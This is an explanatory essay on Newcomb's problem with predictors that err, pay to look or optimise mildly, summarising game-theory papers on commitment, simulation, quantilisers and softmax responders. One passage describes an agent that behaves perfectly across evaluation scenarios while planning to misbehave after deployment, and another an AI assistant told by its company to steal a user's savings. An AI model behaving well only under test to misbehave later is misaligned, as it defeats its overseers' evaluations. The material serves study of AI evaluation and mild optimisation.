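Real predictors make mistakes, and predicting an agent's choice usually takes time or money. If the predictor is a machine with a fixed response rule, its errors become part of that rule, and the time and money it spends don't affect the agent. A predictor with goals has to decide whether to make a prediction and how far to trust it. Two equally accurate predictors can therefore leave the agent with very different amounts of money.

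If a machine reads the agent's upcoming action with 99% accuracy, whichever action it is, and always acts on the result, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000.

Now a player that scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one receives the same reading, and may act on it or ignore it.

### Why a player might disregard its reading

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell 1995) shows that a leader can lose the whole advantage of moving first if there is even a slight chance that the follower misreads the leader's move. The argument also applies to Newcomb's problem.

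Certain one-boxing is not an equilibrium. If it were, the predictor would expect it, dismiss any "two-box" reading as one of the 1% that are wrong, and fill the box whatever the reading. The agent could then gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. Certain two-boxing is an equilibrium, because the predictor expects it, dismisses any "one-box" reading as an error and leaves the box empty, so the agent can do no better than take its $1,000.

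This holds however small the chance of error is. The predictor would dismiss even a reading that is wrong one time in a million, because it is already certain what the agent will do. The only exception is a perfect reading, since a surprising result then can't be a mistake.

Bagwell had competing firms in mind, but his example fits Newcomb's problem exactly. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) analyses a version in which the follower scores 1 for matching the leader's move and 0 otherwise. The leader's payoffs are those of an agent facing $2 or nothing in the opaque box and $1 in the clear one.

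### Two more equilibria

Bagwell's conclusion concerns equilibria in which the agent is certain what it will do. Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that his game also has an equilibrium with randomisation, which lies close to the commitment outcome when the error is small.

Suppose the predictor expects the agent to one-box with probability x and gets a "two-box" reading. The probability that the agent will one-box and the reading is wrong is 0.01x, and the probability that the agent will two-box and the reading is right is 0.99(1 − x). These are equal at x = 0.99. If x is higher, the predictor fills the box despite the reading, and if x is lower, it leaves the box empty. By the same calculation, it disregards a "one-box" reading only if x is below 0.01.

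Now suppose x = 0.99, and let q be the probability that the predictor fills the box after a "two-box" reading. The agent's averages are

one-boxing: M(0.99 + 0.01q),

two-boxing: K + M(0.01 + 0.99q).

The agent will randomise only if one-boxing and two-boxing have equal expected payoffs, which requires 0.98(1 − q)M = K. With the standard payoffs, q is about 0.99898. The predictor then acts on a "two-box" reading about one time in a thousand, and the agent averages about $999,990.

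The third equilibrium is the mirror image. The agent one-boxes with probability 0.01, the predictor fills the box after a "one-box" reading with probability about 0.00102, and the agent averages about $1,010. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) computes all three equilibria for Bagwell's example with a 99% signal and distinguishes a low-commitment from a high-commitment equilibrium. The table uses these terms.

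| Predictor | Agent one-boxes with probability | Agent's average | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that acts on its reading | 1 | $990,000 | 99% | 99% |
| Player, no commitment | 0 | $1,000 | no cases | 100% |
| Player, low commitment | 0.01 | $1,010 | 0.1% | 99.999% |
| Player, high commitment | 0.99 | $999,990 | 99.999% | 0.1% |

In the low- and high-commitment equilibria, the player is right 99% of the time overall, the same as the machine. But the machine would also predict 99% of two-boxers correctly if it faced any, so with the machine a full box is 98 percentage points more likely for a one-boxer than for a two-boxer. With the player, the difference is only 0.1 points, which is the threshold from Step 1 at which the two choices are worth the same.

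An inaccurate reading reduces the agent's average payoff only slightly in the high-commitment equilibrium. If the reading is right 60% of the time, the agent one-boxes with probability 0.6 and averages $998,000, whereas a machine with that accuracy would give a one-boxer an average of $600,000. The equilibrium disappears only when the reading is right less than 50.05% of the time. In Turocy's example, where the large prize is only twice the small one, it disappears below 75%.

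### What decides between them

The payoffs and the error rate are the same in all three equilibria. To choose among them, one has to know what the predictor expects before it looks and what the agent thinks the predictor expects.

Game theorists have not agreed on a general answer. Van Damme and Hurkens combine two theories of how rational players would pick an equilibrium, and the combined theory selects the equilibrium with high commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that some outcome of the error-free game always survives small errors if the payoffs contain no exact coincidences, but this guarantees only that such an equilibrium exists.

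Oechssler and Schlag ask instead where a population of learners would end up. The low-commitment equilibrium is unstable, so it can be set aside. Around the high-commitment equilibrium, two-boxing starts to earn more once over 99% of agents one-box, because predictors then stop believing "two-box" readings. When the share of one-boxers falls below 99%, predictors believe those readings again and one-boxing earns more. Under the most common evolutionary model, the population can cycle like this forever. With a finite population of more than a hundred, a 1% error and rare random changes of strategy, a broad class of learning processes leads to no commitment. Only one of the processes they study always leads to high commitment, and they consider its assumptions about what players know somewhat unrealistic.

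However, their large prize is only twice the small one, so an agent in their game keeps two-boxing unless the predictor believes "one-box" readings about half the time. With the standard payoffs, the agent should switch to one-boxing if the predictor believes them even two times in a thousand. The no-commitment equilibrium still exists, but a very small doubt on the agent's part is enough to upset it.

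Doubt on the predictor's part works even better. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, point out that Bagwell's follower ignores the signal only because it is already certain what the leader did. They think such certainty about another person's unobserved behaviour is rare outside theory. By the calculation above, a predictor with a 99% reading disregards it only if it was already more than 99% sure what the agent would do. If it thought one-boxing between 1% and 99% likely, it acts on the reading just as the machine does. For a 60% reading the range is only 40% to 60%, so a weak reader will often act on its prior expectation instead.

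Suppose that 2% of agents one-box on principle and 2% two-box on principle, and the predictor can't tell who they are. Whatever everyone else does, between 2% and 98% of agents one-box. The predictor therefore always acts on its reading, so everyone else does best by one-boxing, and this is the only equilibrium. One-boxers average $990,000, nearly $10,000 less than under high commitment, because the predictor now acts on its wrong readings too. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report a similar result by Maggi (1999), in which private information about the leader's own payoffs restores most of the value of commitment. Oechssler and Schlag mention another by Adolph (1996), in which players sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their choices. Gardner's correspondents were divided over which choice to make, so a predictor facing them would have had good reason to take a reading.

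Errors also do less damage if the predictor knows when it has seen nothing. If it sees the agent's action perfectly 1% of the time and is otherwise blind, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by one percentage point, whatever the predictor does when blind. That is worth $10,000, more than the $1,000 in the clear box, so the agent one-boxes. The blind predictor expects this and fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. A predictor that sees the action only 1% of the time therefore supports commitment more reliably than one that always gets a reading but is wrong 1% of the time. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that a follower can disregard a doubtful signal but not a move it has plainly seen.

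### An experiment with envelopes

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their payoffs again have the structure of Newcomb's problem, with DM 3.20 or nothing in the opaque box and DM 1.60 in the clear one, plus some fixed amounts. The follower earned DM 1.60 more by matching the leader's choice. The subjects saw only a game tree with neutral labels, so "one-boxing" is this report's name for one of the leader's options.

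In the sessions with errors, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. The leader then drew one of 100 numbered chips. Depending on the chip, the experimenters wrote either the true choice or the opposite one on the outside and sealed the envelope. The follower wrote a response on the envelope before opening it. Each of the three main treatments had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. Another session with 22 people lasted ten rounds.

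| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders one-boxing in first round | In last round | Over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

The first rounds with a 10% error give Bagwell some support, as most leaders did not try to commit. With experience, more of them did, and with a 1% error nearly all leaders ended up one-boxing. One-boxing declined slightly in the error-free treatment, which Huck and Müller attribute to boredom. In the no-commitment equilibrium, followers would always disregard a "one-box" signal, but in the experiment they did so only 16 times in over 200.

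Huck and Müller suggest that experienced subjects may have been playing the high-commitment equilibrium. The leaders' last-round choices are consistent with it, but the followers' choices fit it less well. With these payoffs, that equilibrium requires followers to disregard a "two-box" signal 49% of the time when the error is 1%, and 37.5% of the time when it is 10%. Across all rounds, they disregarded 4 of 18 such signals (22%) at the 1% error and 10 of 84 (12%) at the 10% error. Huck and Müller caution that followers saw few of these signals late in the sessions. Still, the followers look more like the machine, which treats every reading as correct, than like players in any of the three equilibria.

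The signal in this experiment came after the leader's choice, so the results don't bear on the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers about foresight. They do suggest that an agent can expect human predictors to use a fairly reliable reading when they have one.

### When looking costs something

Suppose now that the predictor can see the agent's action without error, but that looking costs it c points. If the predictor is already certain what the agent will do, it gains nothing by looking, so it doesn't look. An agent that was certain to one-box would then do better to take both boxes. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer credit Várdy (2004) with the general result that, however small the cost, commitment has no value in any equilibrium without randomisation.

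Randomisation again solves the problem. Let c = 0.01. If the agent one-boxes with probability 0.99, a predictor that fills the box without looking scores 0.99 on average, and one that looks scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The predictor is therefore indifferent and can look some of the time. If it looks with probability 0.001 and otherwise fills the box blindly, a two-boxer gains $1,000 for certain and loses the million one time in a thousand, so the agent is indifferent too. The agent averages exactly $1,000,000, even though the predictor almost never looks. As before, there is also an equilibrium in which the agent always two-boxes, and one in which it one-boxes 1% of the time, both worth $1,000 to the agent.

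This way out isn't always available. Morgan and Várdy, in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), prove that in many standard games, including ones where firms choose quantities or prices, a small observation cost leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the leader's action were invisible. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer attribute this stronger result to the continuous range of actions in such games, which under certain conditions rules out equilibria with randomisation. A Newcomb agent has only two actions, but the result matters for anyone applying the leader-follower model to, say, a government setting a tax rate.

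Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value if players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one, probably because an agent who sometimes makes mistakes gives the predictor a reason to look. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's summary of an earlier experiment by Morgan and Várdy, commitment kept its value when looking cost little and lost it when looking cost a lot.

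### Simulation games

Kovařík and colleagues turn this into a general model. They start with any two-player game and give one player, the simulator, an extra action. This action reduces the simulator's payoff by a fixed amount c, but lets it learn what the other player will do and then make its best response. The other player doesn't know whether the simulator has used this action.

Their main example concerns Alice, who has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble, which offers an AI assistant to manage them. If Alice hands over the money and the assistant cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If Bobble has told the assistant to steal, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. If Alice can't simulate the assistant, she expects theft and declines the offer. But Bobble shares some of the source code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it and find out what the assistant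 will do.

In the equilibrium with simulation, Bobble defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts Bobble blindly with probability 1/6. Each player's probabilities make the other indifferent. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 in the 7% of cases where Bobble would have stolen it, an average saving of $7,000, which equals the cost of simulating. Defecting earns Bobble $150,000 when Alice trusts blindly, an average of $25,000, the same as cooperating. Compared with walking away, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away, still exists.

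Kovařík and colleagues prove that the value of simulating equals its cost whenever the simulator simulates some of the time but not always. As the price falls, Alice still simulates 5/6 of the time, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent, but Bobble defects less often. Bobble defects 20% of the time when simulating costs $20,000 and 1% of the time when it costs $1,000. Alice gains nothing at $20,000, so she walks away at any higher price. If somebody paid Alice to simulate, she would always do it, and Bobble would be a true leader. The leader-follower game is the limiting case in which simulating costs nothing or less.

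Being able to simulate the other player can hurt the simulator, even when simulation is free and voluntary. It can't hurt the simulator in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as guessing a number, and may help. In one of their examples, the simulated player has an option that is better for it whatever the simulator does. Without simulation, the simulator counts on that choice and gets 2, while the other player gets 1. With simulation, there is a new equilibrium in which the simulated player takes its other option. The simulator sees this, and its best response gives it 1 and the simulated player 2. A predictor with goals may therefore prefer not to be able to predict.

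Prediction can also leave both sides worse off. Suppose two partners could build a business worth 100 to each, but one of them would then have to protect his profits with a four-letter password. If the other partner can simulate him, learn the password and steal the money, he will refuse to collaborate, and neither will get anything. In some games, both players do best when simulation has a cost that is not prohibitive.

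### When the predictor learns only the odds

These results assume that the simulator foresees the agent's action. If the agent uses a random number generator that nobody can predict, the simulator learns only the agent's policy. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can undo the benefits of simulation.

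In their trust game, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob gain $20,000 each. If it defects, Bob takes the $100,000. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000. Bob might start with a robot that always cooperates, but one that cooperates 99% of the time would also pass Alice's inspection. He can lower the rate to 85% before she fails to recover the cost of simulating. He can go lower still, because once Alice has paid to simulate, she will trust any robot that gives her a positive average return, which requires a cooperation rate above 100/120, or about 83.3%. Near that rate she can't recover her $2,000, so she has no reason to simulate, and she doesn't lend the money, as before.

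The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem, but the loss is larger. As in Step 3, an agent whose x the predictor sees for free chooses x = 0.5 and averages $1,000,500. The predictor is then right half the time whatever it does, so it gains nothing from seeing x. An agent that expects the predictor not to look would choose x = 0. Against both policies, a predictor that never looks and always leaves the box empty does as well as one that looks, and it saves the cost of looking. So if looking has any cost, however small, the predictor doesn't look and the agent two-boxes for $1,000. If the predictor could see the action itself at the same small cost, there could be an equilibrium worth $1,000,000 to the agent.

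Giving the simulator intermediate options can fix this. Suppose Alice can also trust the robot partially, which brings both sides $10,000 if it cooperates and costs her $25,000 if it defects. Bob now wants full trust, and to get it his robot must cooperate at least 75/85 (about 88.2%) of the time. Such a robot leaves Alice with a profit. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly submits this robot but occasionally submits one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without simulating. If simulating costs $2,000, Bob submits the defecting robot 8% of the time, and on average Alice gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

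Seeing only the odds also has an advantage, because a randomly generated password stays secret. It is computationally hard in general to determine whether this kind of simulation helps in a given game. But the 2024 paper proves that, subject to some technical conditions, it never makes both sides better off in games where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, a recent extension, lets the simulator test an agent in several scenarios. The agent may then behave perfectly in one scenario because it hopes to misbehave in another. Suppose each test and the deployment draw one of two equally likely scenarios, and misbehaving benefits the agent only after deployment, more so in the second scenario. An agent facing 20 tests then does best by never misbehaving in the first scenario and misbehaving about 9.5% of the time in the second,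 so someone who examined only the first would find no misbehavior.

### Reading a predictor's record

These failures are easy to miss because the predictor's overall accuracy looks excellent. Suppose 990 of the last 1,000 agents one-boxed, and the predictor was right about 990 of them. A machine that reads each agent with 99% accuracy would produce this record on average, but so would a predictor that knows nearly everyone one-boxes and fills every box without examining the agent.

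The results for the ten two-boxers distinguish the machine from the predictor that never looks. The machine would have left nearly all of their boxes empty, while the other predictor would have filled all ten. It is therefore worth comparing how often one-boxers and two-boxers found a full box. With the standard payoffs, one-boxing is better only if the rate for one-boxers is more than 0.1 percentage points higher. Even then, the agents compared must be alike in other ways, because Neal's predictor in Step 1 passes this test by reading people's backgrounds.

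If the predictor is a player, a good split record can also go out of date. A predictor that read past agents carefully because it was unsure about them may stop when nearly all of them choose alike or when reading takes more resources. Similarly, a bank that examined every loan application while a fifth of its borrowers defaulted might approve applications without examining them once almost everyone repays. Its older records would show that it can tell good borrowers from bad ones, but a new applicant also needs to know whether it still reads the applications.

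## Step 5: check how hard the predictor optimises

A predictor that fails the test in Step 2 may still have goals but not pursue them very hard. Macé guessed that game theory would often still be usable in such cases, and gave mild optimisation as an example. A mild optimiser favours options that score well but does not always take the one that scores highest. His guess is roughly right for three common kinds of mild optimiser. The agent can still infer the predictor's likely behaviour from its goals, but it needs at least one more fact about how the predictor chooses, and the agent's own best policy may change.

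Most of the examples below use the familiar predictor, which knows x and wants only to be right. On average, it scores x if it fills the box and 1 − x if it leaves the box empty. Against a perfect optimiser with these goals, the agent's best policy was x = 0.5, which earned $1,000,500 on average.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser starts from a baseline, a probability distribution over its options that represents ordinary behaviour. It ranks the options by expected utility, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the baseline, and picks from that fraction at random. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in a 2016 workshop paper as a design for AI systems whose utility functions might leave out something important. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether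 it causes a crash. If the baseline is what humans would do, a quantiliser is unlikely to do anything very strange.

Suppose the predictor's baseline is a fair coin toss between filling the box and leaving it empty, and q = 0.8. When x is above one half, filling is the better response. The best 80% of the baseline then consists of the 50% where the box is filled and another 30% where it is left empty, so the predictor fills the box with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. When x is below one half, leaving the box empty is the better response, and the predictor fills it with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. One-boxing for certain therefore earns $625,000 on average, and two-boxing for certain earns $376,000.

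With this baseline and any q from 0.5 to 1, someone certain to one-box has a higher chance of a full box than someone certain to two-box, by 1/q − 1. One-boxing pays more on average as long as this difference is more than 0.001, which is true for q below about 0.999. When q is 0.5 or less, the best fraction contains only the better response, so the quantiliser behaves like a perfect optimiser. MIRI's examples of q = 0.1 and q = 0.01 are both in this range, so neither would count as mild here.

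No ordinary utility function explains the 62.5%, except the total indifference that Step 2 set aside. But a quantiliser does maximise expected utility under a constraint. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post that restates Taylor's theorems, explains that no option may be more than 1/q times as likely as in the baseline, and that quantilising gets the most utility within this cap. Here the cap on filling is 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, and the predictor fills the box with exactly that probability. It also responds to changes in its goals, as a strategic player should. If it lost half a point for filling the box, it would switch between its two probabilities at x = 0.75 instead of 0.5.

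The cap also protects the agent. Whatever its goals, this predictor can't leave the box empty more than 62.5% of the time, so a one-boxer would average at least $375,000. But the agent now has to know the baseline, which can matter more than the predictor's goals. The table keeps q at 0.8 and the goals the same.

| Baseline chance of filling | Full boxes for certain one-boxers | Full boxes for certain two-boxers | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns |
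|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 0% | $125,000 | $1,000 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% | $625,000 | $376,000 |
| 90% | 100% | 87.5% | $1,000,000 | $876,000 |

With the even baseline, the agent still gains by shading, which here means sometimes two-boxing to collect the clear box as well. The predictor treats every one-boxing probability x above one half alike, so x = 0.501 earns $625,499. At exactly one half, the predictor's possible responses are equally good, and if the quantiliser then draws from its whole baseline, the agent averages only $500,500.

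When the predictor has more options, mild optimisation can give the agent a reason to shade, which means one-boxing with slightly less than certainty. The predictor from Step 2 puts a share of the million in the box and loses the square of its error. If it optimises perfectly, the agent should always one-box. If it is instead a quantiliser with q = 0.1 and a baseline spread evenly over all shares, it picks at random from the tenth of the shares closest to x, the agent's probability of one-boxing. An agent that always one-boxes gets a share between 0.9 and 1, worth $950,000 on average. The closest tenth is the same at x = 0.95, so the agent can two-box one time in twenty and collect another $50 on average.

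A predictor might also choose q separately for each agent. *When to use quantilization* assumes that options carry hidden costs, which average at most k under the baseline and therefore at most k/q for the quantiliser. It then looks for the q with the best guaranteed result. Suppose k = 0.2 and the baseline is again a fair coin. If x is above 0.7, the predictor does best with q = 0.5, so it always fills the box. If x is below 0.3, it always leaves the box empty. In between, the two options' scores are too close to justify the extra risk, so it sets q = 1 and tosses its coin. The agent should choose x just above 0.7, which earns it almost $1,000,300 on average.

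MIRI mentions that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Part of the difficulty is specifying whether the predictor quantilises each round separately or the whole sequence of responses. If it faces a certain one-boxer ten times and quantilises each round with q = 0.8, it fills the box 62.5% of the time. If it instead ranks whole sequences of ten responses and picks from the best 80%, it fills the box about 55% of the time, and over a hundred rounds about 52%. Most long sequences of coin tosses are about half right, so discarding the worst fifth hardly improves the average.

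### Softmax responders

A softmax responder, which economists call a quantal responder, is more likely to choose an option the better it scores. It gives each option a probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. For the predictor that wants to be right, the chance of a full box is

r(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2x − 1)/τ)).

At a very high temperature the predictor's choice is close to a coin toss, and as the temperature approaches zero the predictor approaches a perfect optimiser. At τ = 0.25 it fills the box for 98.2% of agents who are certain to one-box and 1.8% of those who are certain to two-box.

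This predictor also has something like a utility function. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a softmax responder as maximising expected utility plus an entropy term, where entropy measures how spread out its choice is. Facing a certain one-boxer at τ = 0.25, the predictor loses 0.018 points of accuracy and gains entropy worth 0.0225 points. A predictor would behave the same way if it always took the option that looked best but saw each score with a random error from a particular distribution. This error is in the predictor's evaluation of its own options, whereas the error in Step 4 was in the signal about the agent.

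This kind of mild optimisation changes the agent's best policy. At τ = 0.25, lowering x from 1 to 0.99 earns the agent an expected $10 more from the clear box but $1,469 less from the opaque one, because the predictor is slightly less likely to fill it. The agent therefore does best by one-boxing for certain, with an expected payoff of about $982,000. The two effects balance at a temperature of about 0.1, and below that the agent again gains by lowering x slightly below 1.

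| Temperature | Best x | Agent's average at best x | Average at x = 1 | Average at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $731,059 | $731,059 | $500,500 |
| 0.25 | 1 | $982,014 | $982,014 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | $999,955 | $999,955 | $500,500 |
| 0.05 | 0.765 | $1,000,210 | $1,000,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.561 | $1,000,434 | $1,000,000 | $500,500 |

The last column shows what happens to an agent that one-boxes half the time because it believes the predictor optimises perfectly and breaks ties in the agent's favour. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) proves that a softmax follower splits exact ties evenly at every temperature. The agent's expected payoff at x = 0.5 is therefore $500,500, the average of $1,000,500 and $500, rather than the $1,000,500 given by the usual solution.

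The standard remedy of moving slightly off the tie doesn't work against a softmax follower, because its odds depend on the difference in scores relative to the temperature. At τ = 0.05, an agent that moves to x = 0.5001 raises its chance of a full box from 50% to only 50.1%. It has to move to about x = 0.765 before the box is reliably full.

Rahman and colleagues tested this in simulations of computer networks. A defender decides where to place decoys, and an attacker who knows the odds picks a target. Real networks contain many identical machines, so the attacker is often indifferent between targets that matter differently to the defender. Commitments computed for a softmax attacker beat the standard ones by 46% to 175%, including when the defender assumed the wrong temperature or the wrong model of the attacker's errors.

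Newcomb's problem has a similar asymmetry. An agent that always one-boxes gives up at most $500 if the predictor is a perfect optimiser. An agent that plays x = 0.51 against a predictor with τ = 0.25 averages about $520,500, which is more than $460,000 less than it would get by always one-boxing. The agent should therefore always one-box unless it has very good evidence that the temperature is low.

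### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any option that scores at least some set level. Let the level be 0.4. If x is above 0.6, leaving the box empty scores less than 0.4, so the predictor has to fill it. If x is below 0.4, it has to leave the box empty. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, both responses are good enough, and nothing in the predictor's goals says which it will choose. An agent at x = 0.5 can conclude only that it will average somewhere between $500 and $1,000,500. (With a level of 0.6 there would be values of x at which neither response is good enough, and one would have to say what the predictor does then.)

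MIRI notes that a common objection to satisficing as a safety measure is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because maximising is an effective way to reach the satisficer's target level. The term "satisficer" therefore covers a wide range of predictors. It includes a perfect optimiser, whenever the target level is within reach, and a predictor that dislikes the agent and picks whichever acceptable response hurts it most.

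A satisficer is still a player in a limited sense, because changing its payoffs changes which responses it finds acceptable. An agent can use this without guessing how the satisficer chooses among acceptable responses. At x = 0.61, filling the box is the only acceptable response, so the agent is guaranteed an average of $1,000,390.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) develops this cautious approach into a general theory. The follower may choose any response whose payoff to it is less than δ below that of its best response, and the leader assumes it will choose the one that is worst for the leader. The reason for the shortfall doesn't matter. The follower might be lazy, misperceive the leader's policy, or have slightly different payoffs from the ones the leader has in mind.

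For the predictor that wants to be right, leaving the box empty falls short of filling it by 2x − 1. The agent can rule out an empty box by making this at least δ, so it chooses

x = (1 + δ)/2.

With δ = 0.2 this is x = 0.6, which is worth $1,000,400, so being cautious costs the agent $100 compared with the usual solution. With δ = 1 the agent has to one-box every time and gets $1,000,000. If δ is even slightly more than 1, no policy rules out an empty box, and the agent can guarantee itself only the $1,000 from two-boxing.

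The drop comes where δ passes what Gan and colleagues call the inducibility gap. This is the largest margin for which the leader can make each possible response the follower's best by at least that much. In this example the gap is 1. They prove that while δ is below the gap, the leader loses at most a fraction δ/gap of its full range of payoffs. With δ = 0.2, that allows a loss of up to $200,200, so the bound can be very loose. Once δ exceeds the gap, the leader's payoff can fall suddenly.

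A demanding predictor leaves the agent fewer safe choices. The threshold player from Step 2 that fills the box at x ≥ 0.9 gains 0.1 by filling it correctly, so the gap is 0.1. If the player ignores differences of 0.05, the agent can choose x = 0.95 and rely on a full box. If it ignores differences of 0.2, the agent can't rely on a full box whatever x it chooses.

The gap is zero for the payoffs that produce Nozick's rule, because the predictor is indifferent even when the agent is certain to one-box. Under the usual solution, the agent gets $1,000,000. A softmax predictor fills the box half the time at x = 1, however low its temperature, so the agent gets $500,000 on average. A robust solution guarantees the agent only $1,000, however small δ is.

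The robust solution is easy to find when the follower has two possible responses, but Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating it closely is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method. The usual commitment and the one that guards against every possible response are not safe substitutes. In one of their examples, both are worse than the robust commitment by at least a quarter of the leader's payoff range. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) covers a leader with several followers, who may reach only an approximate equilibrium among themselves. The leader plans for these approximate equilibria because the exact ones can shift a lot when it changes its policy slightly.

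### How people respond to commitments

Most of the evidence on mild human followers comes from security games. The leader divides guards among several targets at random, and the follower, who knows the probabilities, chooses one to attack. In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011) found that their new methods of planning for human attackers did better with human subjects than the leading existing method. Rahman and colleagues report that later experiments with people supported the quantal model, and that a deployed security system called PROTECT uses it. They also mention a rival method, MATCH, which limits the damage from an attacker's deviations without modelling them. It can do better than quantal methods when the leader misestimates the attacker's temperature.

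Wu and colleagues collect estimates of how sharply people respond to payoffs that run from 0 to 1. As temperatures, one estimate is about 0.13, and others range from about 0.06 to 0.25. Shading starts to benefit the agent when the temperature falls below about 0.1, which is within this range. Against a predictor at 0.13, always one-boxing is best and averages about $999,500. Against one at 0.06, the agent could gain roughly $150 by shading. But the people studied were mostly choosing targets or playing laboratory games, and someone who predicts others for a living might be more careful.

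The softmax formula is doubtful as a description of how people choose. In *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) had subjects play versions of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. They estimated the errors from the data without assuming a formula. Very small and very large errors were more common than softmax implies, and moderate ones were rarer. Subjects also tended to choose whichever option was at the top of the screen. Their tests strongly rejected softmax, but for 70% of participants they did not reject the more general idea that people choose the best option subject to random error.

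Large errors are a particular problem for an agent that wants to shade. How far it should lower x depends on how quickly the predictor's mistakes become more common just below x = 1. The agent will have little data on this because mistakes are rare there.

### Noise that fits anything

Once a predictor may make errors, noise can explain every failure of the utility test if we may choose the noise freely. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that, in any single game, suitable random errors can account for any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the errors average zero for every option and are independent of each other.

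Their construction is easy to apply to Newcomb's problem. Suppose a predictor leaves the box empty for 90% of people who are certain to one-box. We can still model it as wanting to be right, so that filling the box is worth 1 to it and leaving it empty is worth 0, if we let it misjudge the value of an empty box. Its error adds 1.5 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 13.5 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. Nine times in ten, an empty box looks worth 1.5, which is more than 1, so the predictor leaves it empty. The model fits the data perfectly, even though it describes a predictor that wants to be right and is wrong 90% of the time.

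Haile and colleagues conclude that one can infer nothing about a player's payoffs from behaviour in a single game without restricting the noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion about inferring goals from behaviour. A predictor that is always right may want to be right and choose well, or it may want to be wrong and always choose its worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle such cases, because the perverse explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one.

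The quantal model is testable because it assumes that the noise stays the same when the payoffs change. In Newcomb's problem, changing x changes the predictor's payoff from each response, so one can test the model by comparing responses to different policies. With fixed noise, the chance of a full box must move in only one direction as x rises. A predictor that follows the band rule from Step 2 with some errors, filling the box 10% of the time at x = 0.3, 90% at x = 0.5 and 10% at x = 0.7, therefore fails the test whatever the noise looks like.

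If the agent knows the form of the noise, a mild predictor can be easier to learn about than a perfect one. Wu and colleagues show that a leader can recover everything relevant about a softmax follower's payoffs from its response probabilities under a set of well-chosen policies, as many as the leader has actions. *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) studies the same kind of learning in games with many stages. A Newcomb agent has two actions, so two policies are enough. Suppose a softmax predictor fills the box for 98.2% of certain one-boxers and 1.8% of certain two-boxers. The agent can then work out that the predictor will fill the box 69% of the time at x = 0.6. If the predictor were a perfect optimiser, the two rates would be 100% and 0%, and the agent could not work out the threshold from them.

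That 69% depends on how the predictor's errors are distributed. If they were spread evenly over a range, the same two figures would imply about 60% at x = 0.6. So the agent needs other evidence about the noise, such as the predictor's behaviour at other policies or in other games.

Uniform noise also changes Step 2's conclusion about Bell and colleagues' predictor, which fills the box with probability x. Suppose a predictor knows x and tries to predict correctly, but misjudges the difference between its two scores, 2x − 1, by an error distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. It fills the box whenever 2x − 1 plus the error is positive, which happens with probability x. It therefore behaves identically to a machine that draws one sample from the agent's policy and acts on it.

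Changing the stakes may distinguish the player from the machine, depending on how they are changed. Doubling both of the player's payoffs would raise its chance of filling the box at x = 0.6 from 60% to 70% if its noise stayed the same. But Haile and colleagues cite evidence that people's noise can grow with the stakes, and if the noise doubled too, the player would stay at 60%, just like the machine. Making one response worse is safer. Subtracting half a point from the predictor's payoff for filling the box makes leaving it empty the better response at x = 0.6. The player then fills the box only 35% of the time, while the machine still fills it 60% of the time.

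## Step 6: check which hypotheses the predictor can hold

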